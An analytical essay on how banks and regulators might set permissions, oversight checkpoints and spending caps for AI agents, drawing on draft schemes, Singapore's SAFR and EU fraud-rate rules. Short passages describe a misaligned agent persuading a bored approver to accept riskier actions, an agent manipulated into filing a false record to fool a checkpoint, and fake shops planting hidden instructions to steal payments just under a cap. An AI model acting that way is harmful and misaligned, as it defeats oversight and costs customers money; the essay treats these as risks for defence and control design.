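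| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | A person, after a handover | Closing low-risk trading alerts |
| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Declining a suspicious card payment |

An agent with an unspecified boundary gets the status U, for "unprofiled", and the bank has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

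Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile figures | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
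| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
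| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It multiplies what the agent can do |

A refund agent that pays customers would probably belong in A9, and one that only recommends refunds in A4. The tier alone is a poor measure of risk. Judged by its actions, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for a person to approve with one click. A group of agents can also do what none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, one might retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. The draft therefore requires a bank to test such a group as one system.

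### A coding agent's permission

One of the draft's two full examples is an agent that writes software inside a bank. It may open a pull request, a proposed code change that someone else reviews.

| Part of the Profile | What the example specifies |
|---|---|
| Tier | T2 |
| Domain | Internal software development, in listed code stores and test systems |
| Permitted | Read code, run tests, draft code, open and comment on pull requests |
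| Prohibited | Merge or deploy code, change access controls, change the build system's settings, read secrets |
| Controls | Human approval to merge, minimal credentials, a full log |
| Floors | No attempted catastrophic action during the test, no unrecoverable tool failure, and recognition of the domain's edge above a "mandatory threshold" |
| Expiry | One month, or any material change to the model, tools or controls |

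A floor is a pass-or-fail condition, and good results elsewhere can't make up for failing it. The draft doesn't give a value for the mandatory threshold, so the month is the only quantity in the example.

The strength of a floor such as "no attempted catastrophic action" depends on how many times the bank runs the test. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without an attempt show with 95% confidence that the agent attempts such an action in at most 1% of runs. Thirty runs show only that the rate is below about 10%. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests from agents each week, after human review. At that volume, an agent that passed all 300 runs could still make about 13 attempts a week.

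A bank that wants to pass also has a reason to run few tests. An agent that attempts something catastrophic in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of getting through 30 runs without an attempt, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. Hsu and colleagues say that a bank should run more tests when results vary or mistakes are costly, but they leave how many tests to run as a research question.

### Why there is no overall score

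Banks that test an agent give separate results for measures such as task success, rule-breaking, blocked actions and recovery. The draft does not combine these into a composite score, because a high average could hide a critical failure.

The Profile has three levels of assurance, which rank the evidence about the agent, not the agent itself. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests in those systems. Each of the four axes (tier, domain, actions and controls) can reach a different level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. For example, if an assessor has verified three axes but the bank has only documented its controls, the Profile is at Level 1.

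An agent with a Level 3 Profile that moves money may be far more dangerous than a Level 1 agent that only searches policy documents. A hurried buyer could easily miss this and mistake Level 3 for a safety grade.

The draft allows comparative grades only on a Benchmarked Profile, for which an independent assessor runs the agent in a shared test environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time. This restriction is sensible because one bank's tests may be much easier than another's. But the shared environment differs from a bank's real systems, so a good grade is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform at that bank. Building the environment is the last of five planned phases, and probably the most expensive.

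Until then, a non-expert can read a list of what an agent may do but can't tell which of two agents with the same list fails less often. A Profile could partly solve this without a composite score by including a certified bound for the single worst failure and the number of runs it is based on.

### Permissions that can't be ranked

One Profile's permission is wider than another's only if it is at least as permissive on all four axes, so few pairs of Profiles can be ranked this way. For example, neither of two systems described in the draft has a wider permission than the other. One is a T2 agent that repairs failed payments and may write internal notes but not move funds, and the other is a T4 system that declines card payments within milliseconds.

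The tiers also don't rank agents by safety. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person. They suggest that regulators use the four axes to sort agents into risk groups, but give no rule for combining the axes.

### Certificates for autonomy

The earlier *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) does give an agent a single level, from 1 to 5, based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 4, the user only approves important actions or removes obstacles. At level 5, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.

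Under one proposed scheme, a developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run private tests and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one set of tools, one model and one environment.

Feng and colleagues also propose a method for finding an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. The tester sets a target success rate, T, and runs the agent alone. If the agent falls short of T, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches it. Suppose a refund agent resolves 85% of test cases alone, 93% with approvals and 97% with advice as well. It gets level 5 if T is 80%, level 4 if T is 90% and level 3 if T is 95%.

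Here a measured rate does determine a permission. But someone still has to choose T, and a plain success rate counts a wrong $5 refund the same as a wrong $5,000 one. The method is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A more capable model would need less help to reach T, so it would tend to get a higher autonomy level even if its developer changed nothing else.

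### Holding an agent below its ability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ExxonMobil staff, gives each agent a capability level from C1 to C5 and an Allowed Autonomy Level from A1 to A5 (unrelated to the action classes above). The agent's capability level determines the highest autonomy level it can be given. Reviewers then use the company's risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable at that level or to choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the team has to redesign the system.

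The paper describes two agents in use, both with permissions set one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue the whole goal unsupervised (C4), but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so people supervise it and approve consequential actions (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but it may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

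The company can raise or lower the permission without reassessing the agent's capability. It might start the data agent at A2, move it to A3 after building better ways to reverse repairs, and return it to A2 if conditions worsen. Reviewers make these decisions by judgment, without a failure rate, so another company with the same agent could reasonably choose a different level.

### Whether capable agents are more reliable

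Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether a company can expect to relax its limits whenever a more capable model comes out. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times per task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

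An overall reliability score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The consistency result partly reflects how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in all five scores 1, but so does one that fails all five. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding nine times in ten therefore drops from 1 to 0.64, although any buyer would prefer the improved agent.

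Other parts of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. Their ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where it got worse in some of the newest models. This is a concern for T3 permissions, which rely on the agent to ask for help when it is likely to be wrong.

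The most common violation in the customer-service tests was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score so that averaging doesn't hide them. Their safety score still multiplies frequency by severity, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.96, as one that commits a minor violation in 16%.

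The study is good evidence that a company shouldn't widen a permission just because a new model is more accurate. But it covers only two sets of tasks, and its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Its 130 ordinary runs per model on the customer-service tasks are also far too few to detect failure rates as low as those on the refund certificates.

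### Checking each action in Singapore

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has worked with banks and technology companies on a way to check agents while they act. They published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

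SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out the steps:

1. The agent submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a register.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply, including the bank's policies and the customer's instructions.
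4. It denies the action, sends it to a person, executes it, or lets it proceed under observation.
5. It writes the decision to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can build the checks into its agents or place a gateway in front of its systems to intercept the agents' requests. The gateway suits agents that the bank already uses.

Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that determine which of the four outcomes applies: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, how it affects customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. (Boksic's company sells software for monitoring such requests.) The agent's failure rate isn't among them. SAFR can stop a refund that exceeds the agent's authority, but a refund of an ordinary amount to the wrong customer could pass every rule. Boksic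 also reports that the SAFR paper acknowledges that an attacker could deceive the checkpoint by manipulating an agent into submitting a false but consistent record of its steps.

Hsu and colleagues consider SAFR complementary to their scheme. A Profile declares a boundary that outsiders can inspect, and a checkpoint enforces it.

MAS now plans a "know your agent" protocol for agents that customers send to banks. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced the protocol in a speech on 19 November (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). A bank would learn whom an agent represents, what authority and instructions it has, and how reliable it is, then decide what to allow. The information on reliability could include a certified bound, but Goh doesn't report how MAS will measure reliability.

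### When approval becomes automatic

A T2 permission depends on people reading what they approve. Research on automation since the 1980s suggests that people who supervise a competent machine become slow and inattentive. Hsu and colleagues therefore want banks to check the approval log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings.

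Rejection rates are hard to interpret when an agent rarely fails. A clerk who checks the cheaper refund product would see a serious error in about one of every 100,000 answers, so a careful clerk and a careless one would both approve almost everything.

The draft's better test plants wrong proposals among the real ones and blocks them before they take effect. If a clerk catches 45 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Hsu and colleagues don't set a pass mark, and they say researchers still need to find out whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases. They also want safeguards to stop employers from using the results to punish staff.

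Feng and colleagues likewise leave rubber-stamping as an open question, and add that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading a bored user to approve riskier actions. SAFR has the same weakness wherever it sends an action to a person. If a bank's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the checkpoint escalates 2% of them, staff have 200 to review. At three minutes each, that takes ten hours, and staff with less time will skim the actions they review.

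### Updates and the evidence they erase

Under the draft, a Profile normally becomes void when the bank adds a new use or a more consequential class of action, removes a critical control, or changes the model in a way that could alter its tested behaviour. In one example, a supplier releases a new model version, and the bank suspends the payment agent's Profile until it retests the agent. Feng and colleagues would also require a developer to renew its certificate after a change, with a quicker procedure for minor changes.

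These rules limit how much evidence a company can collect before it widens a permission. Suppose clerks check 100 proposed refunds a day and find no serious errors in a month. Those 3,000 cases support an upper bound of one serious error in 1,000 refunds. If planted errors show that the clerks catch only 60% of mistakes, the bound weakens to about one in 600. A model update at the end of the month resets the count to zero. To support a bound of one in 100,000 between monthly updates, the company would need 10,000 refunds a day and clerks who missed no errors.

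A company that wants to let its agent act without approval may therefore be better off keeping an older model for a year than installing each new one. Changing models affects SAFR's rules less, because a rule such as a spending cap applies to an action regardless of which model proposed it.

Updates are a bigger problem for banks that build many agents on one platform. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. Under the draft, such a platform could have its own Profile, and every agent on it would inherit that Profile's limits. This would make it easy to profile thousands of agents. But a material change to the platform, or a single breach of its limits, would void every agent's Profile.

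### Firms that classify themselves

At Levels 1 and 2, a bank describes and tests its own agent. The bank can label a T3 agent as T2, which suggests closer supervision, or choose an easy domain and a narrow definition of "catastrophic". ExxonMobil's reviewers also assess their own company's agents, but they have less to gain from a favorable assessment if nobody outside the company relies on it.

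Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the incentive. Their main defence is to classify agents by evidence and to treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled. They plan to check the vocabulary by asking different people to classify the same agents, and to judge Level 2 by whether it shows banks something unexpected, such as permissions broader than their policies allow. They leave it to pilot projects to show whether these defences are strong enough.

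Feng and colleagues rely on an outside body from the start, whereas the draft does so only at Level 3. The draft does not yet specify who would qualify as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Someone independent of the bank would also need to choose the scenarios and the number of runs. If the bank chose them, even an honest assessor could verify an agent that had passed 30 easy trials.

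## Payment limits set by fraud rates, applied to an AI agent

European payments law already uses a failure rate to set a payment limit. Since 2019, banks and other payment firms in the EU have normally had to confirm an online buyer's identity with two separate proofs, such as a password and a code sent to the buyer's phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) allows a firm to skip this check, known as strong customer authentication, on payments that look low-risk, up to a maximum amount that depends on the firm's fraud rate.

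The limits in the table come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017). The average losses assume that a firm's fraud rate is exactly at the threshold and that the rate is the same for its largest exempt payments as for its other payments.

| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate, cards | Average fraud on that payment | Highest fraud rate, bank transfers | Average fraud on that payment |
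|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

The tolerated loss varies with the payment limit. If 13 cents per card payment were acceptable at every level, a firm with a fraud rate of 0.01% could skip the check on payments of up to €1,300. The law caps the limit at €500, so a card firm has to cut its fraud rate to a thirteenth to get a limit five times as high.

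### How a firm earns and loses the limit

Under the rules in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a firm calculates its fraud rate by dividing the total value of its fraudulent remote payments by the total value of all its remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. The firm must count a fraud even if it later recovers the money.

A fraud rate based on value can hide many small thefts, as *psd2 risk and reward* (2017) pointed out before the rules took effect. A firm that handles €10 million of online card payments in a quarter can have €13,000 of fraud and still meet the 0.13% threshold, whether that is 13 thefts of €1,000 or 1,300 thefts of €10.

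The rate also combines payments that went through the identity check with payments that were exempt from it. Suppose 80% of a firm's payments by value are checked and have a fraud rate of 0.02%, while the other 20% are exempt and have a rate of 0.20%. The overall rate is 0.056%, so the firm may skip checks on payments up to €250, although the rate for its exempt payments alone is too high even for the €100 threshold.

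Even with a low fraud rate, the firm can exempt a payment only if it analyses the payment as it happens and finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending or malware on the buyer's device.

A firm whose fraud rate rises above a threshold must tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the threshold for two consecutive quarters, the firm loses the exemption at that level. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the threshold. An aircraft's ETOPS approval, by contrast, doesn't lapse automatically.

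### What the exemption has done

The European Banking Authority (EBA) says that only the firm applying the exemption needs a low fraud rate. A shop can therefore offer its customers a quicker checkout by choosing a payment firm with little fraud, though the buyer's bank can still insist on a check. This gives payment firms a reason to compete by keeping fraud low. Regulators publish totals rather than each firm's rate, so outsiders can't tell whether firms compete this way, or whether their rates cluster just below the thresholds.

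According to the EBA and European Central Bank's joint *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), this exemption covered about 29% of the remote card payments that skipped strong authentication in 2024. Fraud made up 0.08% to 0.09% of the value of those exempt payments, down from 0.10% to 0.11% in 2022. The rate for all card payments was 0.033%, but that figure includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer.

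These figures don't measure how much fraud the exemption causes, because nobody knows what the rate would have been if firms had checked the same payments. But the EBA suggests fraudsters may be targeting payments that fall under common exemptions.

Fewer firms use the exemption than lawmakers would like, so the final compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation, published by the Council of the EU, calls for clearer rules and audits. The text keeps fraud risk and payment size among the grounds for an exemption but leaves the details to the EBA, which would have a year from the law's entry into force to draft new standards. The current thresholds may change as a result. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after entry into force. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, explains that EU governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but Parliament still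 had to vote on it.

The new text calls for an assessment of whether firms should be allowed to report only the fraud for which they alone are liable. Allowing this would make the measure easier to game. A firm that had a fraud rate of 0.12% and was solely liable for half of that fraud could report 0.06% and move from the €100 limit to the €250 limit without reducing fraud.

### From test results to a payment cap

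The same approach could work for an AI agent that shops and pays bills for a household. An error means paying the wrong seller, paying the wrong amount or buying something the customer didn't ask for. Suppose an assessor gives the agent 30,000 independent, realistic purchases and finds no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate is at most about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

To turn that bound into a cap, let N be the number of payments a year, p the bound on the error rate, and C the cap on each payment. If every payment is as large as the cap allows and every error loses the whole payment, the average yearly loss is at most

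N × p × C

If L is the average yearly loss that someone has decided to tolerate, the highest acceptable cap is

C = L / (N × p)

With 500 payments a year and a tolerated loss of $100, the cap is 100 / (500 × 0.0001), or $2,000. After n error-free tests, p is about 3/n, so the formula becomes

C = L × n / (3 × N)

The cap therefore rises in proportion to the number of error-free tests, without jumps like the one at 0.06% in the European table, where a tiny improvement makes the limit much higher.

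A cap on each payment doesn't limit how long the agent can run before someone looks at what it has bought. A second rule, the one that spaced the clerk's checks on the refund product, can keep the chance of any error between two checks below 1%. If k is the number of unattended payments,

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 0.01, so k ≤ ln 0.99 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.01 / p

| Error-free tests | Bound on the error rate | Cap per payment | Payments between checks |
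|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | 1,000 |

At 500 payments a year, the customer would have to review the agent's purchases about every ten weeks in the first case and every two years in the second. Under the second rule, a wrong $2 payment counts the same as a wrong $2,000 one, so the rule suits customers who care about mistakes of any size.

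One error in the 30,000 tests would lower the cap from $2,000 to about $1,270. The maker would have a strong reason to argue that the customer's instructions were ambiguous, so the assessor should define what counts as an error before testing begins.

The formula is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that all 500 payments are at the cap, and few people spend that much. A household that makes 500 payments averaging $60 spends $30,000 a year, and at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 it would lose $3 on average. A yearly budget would be more flexible. At that error rate, the same $100 tolerance allows $1 million of spending a year, however the customer divides it into payments, but a budget alone would also allow a single payment of $1 million.

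### Attackers who aim below the cap

The assessor's tests don't cover deliberate attacks. Someone could build a fake shop whose pages contain hidden instructions for the agent, and charge $1,999 to stay under the $2,000 cap.

If the agent meets five such shops a year and obeys 1% of them, there are 0.05 successful attacks a year on average. The formula then becomes L divided by the sum of ordinary errors and successful attacks.

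| Error-free tests | Ordinary errors a year | Successful attacks a year | Cap per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.05 | None | $2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.005 | None | $20,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | $1,800 |

The attacks halve the first cap and cut the second by more than 90%. Once attacks cause most of the losses, further tests on honest shops barely raise the cap, so the maker would do better to spend the money on making the agent resist attacks. Even $1,800 may be too high, since a higher cap makes each attack more profitable and would probably attract more of them.

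An attacker can also split a theft into ten payments of $1,700, so the agent needs limits on its total daily spending and on payments to any one new seller. It could also copy the European requirement to check each payment for warning signs, however low its overall error rate is.

### Shared faults and ruinous losses

One fault can affect thousands of customers at once, for example if an update makes the agent misread a common type of invoice and overpay. A company that has promised to refund every error would then have to refund all of those customers at about the same time. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the average loss.

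Suppose such a fault affects 10,000 customers before anyone stops the agent, and each loses $2,000. The company owes $20 million. If it can cover only $10 million, it has to lower the cap to $1,000 or find a way to stop the agent after 5,000 customers. Stopping sooner is probably better for customers, since a lower cap would also block large payments they want to make.

A low average loss can also include a loss that the customer couldn't recover from. With 300,000 error-free tests, the cap is $20,000 and the chance of an error in a year is at most 0.5%. A household with $5,000 in savings might reasonably refuse that risk, even though the average loss is only $100. The cap should be the lower of the formula's result and the most that the customer can afford to lose in one payment. If the household can afford to lose $3,000, tests beyond the first 45,000 don't raise its cap.

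Some errors cost much more than the payment. An agent that sends a $400 insurance premium to the wrong company could leave a house uninsured when a fire destroys it. A cap on payment size doesn't prevent this, so the agent should ask for approval before making any payment, even a small one, whose failure would have serious consequences.

### When the customer or the agent changes

A cap calculated for one customer can be wrong for another. A small business that makes 5,000 payments a year needs a cap of $200 to keep its average loss within the same $100. The business might well accept a larger loss, but it has to decide that itself rather than copy the household's cap.

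The error rate can also rise when the maker updates the model or customers start using the agent with unfamiliar sellers. The European rule deals with changes by requiring payment firms to recalculate their fraud rate from real payments. But a firm gets two quarters before it loses the exemption, which would be far too long for a popular agent. If a million customers each made 500 payments a year through the agent, it would make 250 million payments in six months. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would make 250,000 errors before it lost its permission.

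With that many customers, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,400 errors a day instead of at most 140. The company could detect the higher rate within days if customers reported errors promptly. Many people look at their card statement only once a month, so the company should also check a random sample of purchases itself.

### Who should choose the tolerated loss

The $100 in the formula is a choice about acceptable risk, which testing the agent cannot determine. Safety regulators have published criteria for such choices. The best known are in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

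HSE generally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, which is that an accident that kills 50 or more people should have a probability of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

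These figures concern death and can't be converted into dollars, but a payments regulator could copy their structure. It could set a maximum tolerated loss, let customers choose a lower one, and require the agent's makers to fix errors that are cheap to fix even when the agent is within its limit. A separate limit on the total loss from one fault would correspond to HSE's criterion for disasters.

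A regulator could start from existing card fraud when setting the maximum tolerated loss. At the European rate of 0.033%, a household that spends $30,000 a year by card has about $10 of fraud a year on average. If the regulator decided that an agent's errors should cost no more than this, the tolerated loss would fall from $100 to $10. For the same agent and the same evidence, the cap after 30,000 tests would fall from $2,000 to $200.

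The agent's maker shouldn't choose the tolerated loss alone, because a higher cap makes its product more attractive while customers bear the losses. That objection is weaker if the maker has to refund every error. European payment firms take on liability for unauthorised payments when they skip the identity check, and the European Banking Authority thinks caution may explain why they rarely use the risk-based exemption for bank transfers. But liability rules don't always protect customers, who in 2024 bore 38% of losses from card fraud and about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers.

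The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to set the maximum, the customer to choose a cap within it, and the maker to pay for errors below the cap.

### Spending caps on sale today

Companies have begun to offer spending caps for AI agents. Visa said its payment feature in ChatGPT would include spending limits, require approval and work only at approved retailers, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers*. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Walmart announced in October that its Agent Profiles would let customers set a spending limit and require their approval before an agent completes a purchase. The payment processor FIS is promoting virtual cards for agents, with built-in limits and lists of permitted sellers.

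Other cards authorize an agent for anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget, according to *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS. PYMNTS points out that an agent can stay under its limit and still exceed its authority. For example, an agent given $500 for a train ticket could buy $400 headphones instead. A list of permitted sellers would prevent that purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a ticket for the wrong day.

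JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). This sets the limit for that payment method at zero, regardless of how reliable the agent is.

None of these reports mentions a cap based on a measured error rate. Walmart's customers choose their own limits, so the limits at least reflect what they can afford to lose. But a customer who doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes can't tell whether a $200 limit means an average loss of 10 cents a year or $100.

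Customers could try to learn an agent's error rate from experience. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, says people have to gain confidence through use before they let agents pay for them, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). Trust probably does develop this way, but one person's purchases are very weak evidence of the error rate. After 20 purchases without an error, its 95% upper bound is still about 14%. With 500 payments a year and a tolerated loss of $100, the formula would give a cap of $1.44. A card network could support a much higher cap by combining all its customers' records, if it also recorded which purchases were mistakes.
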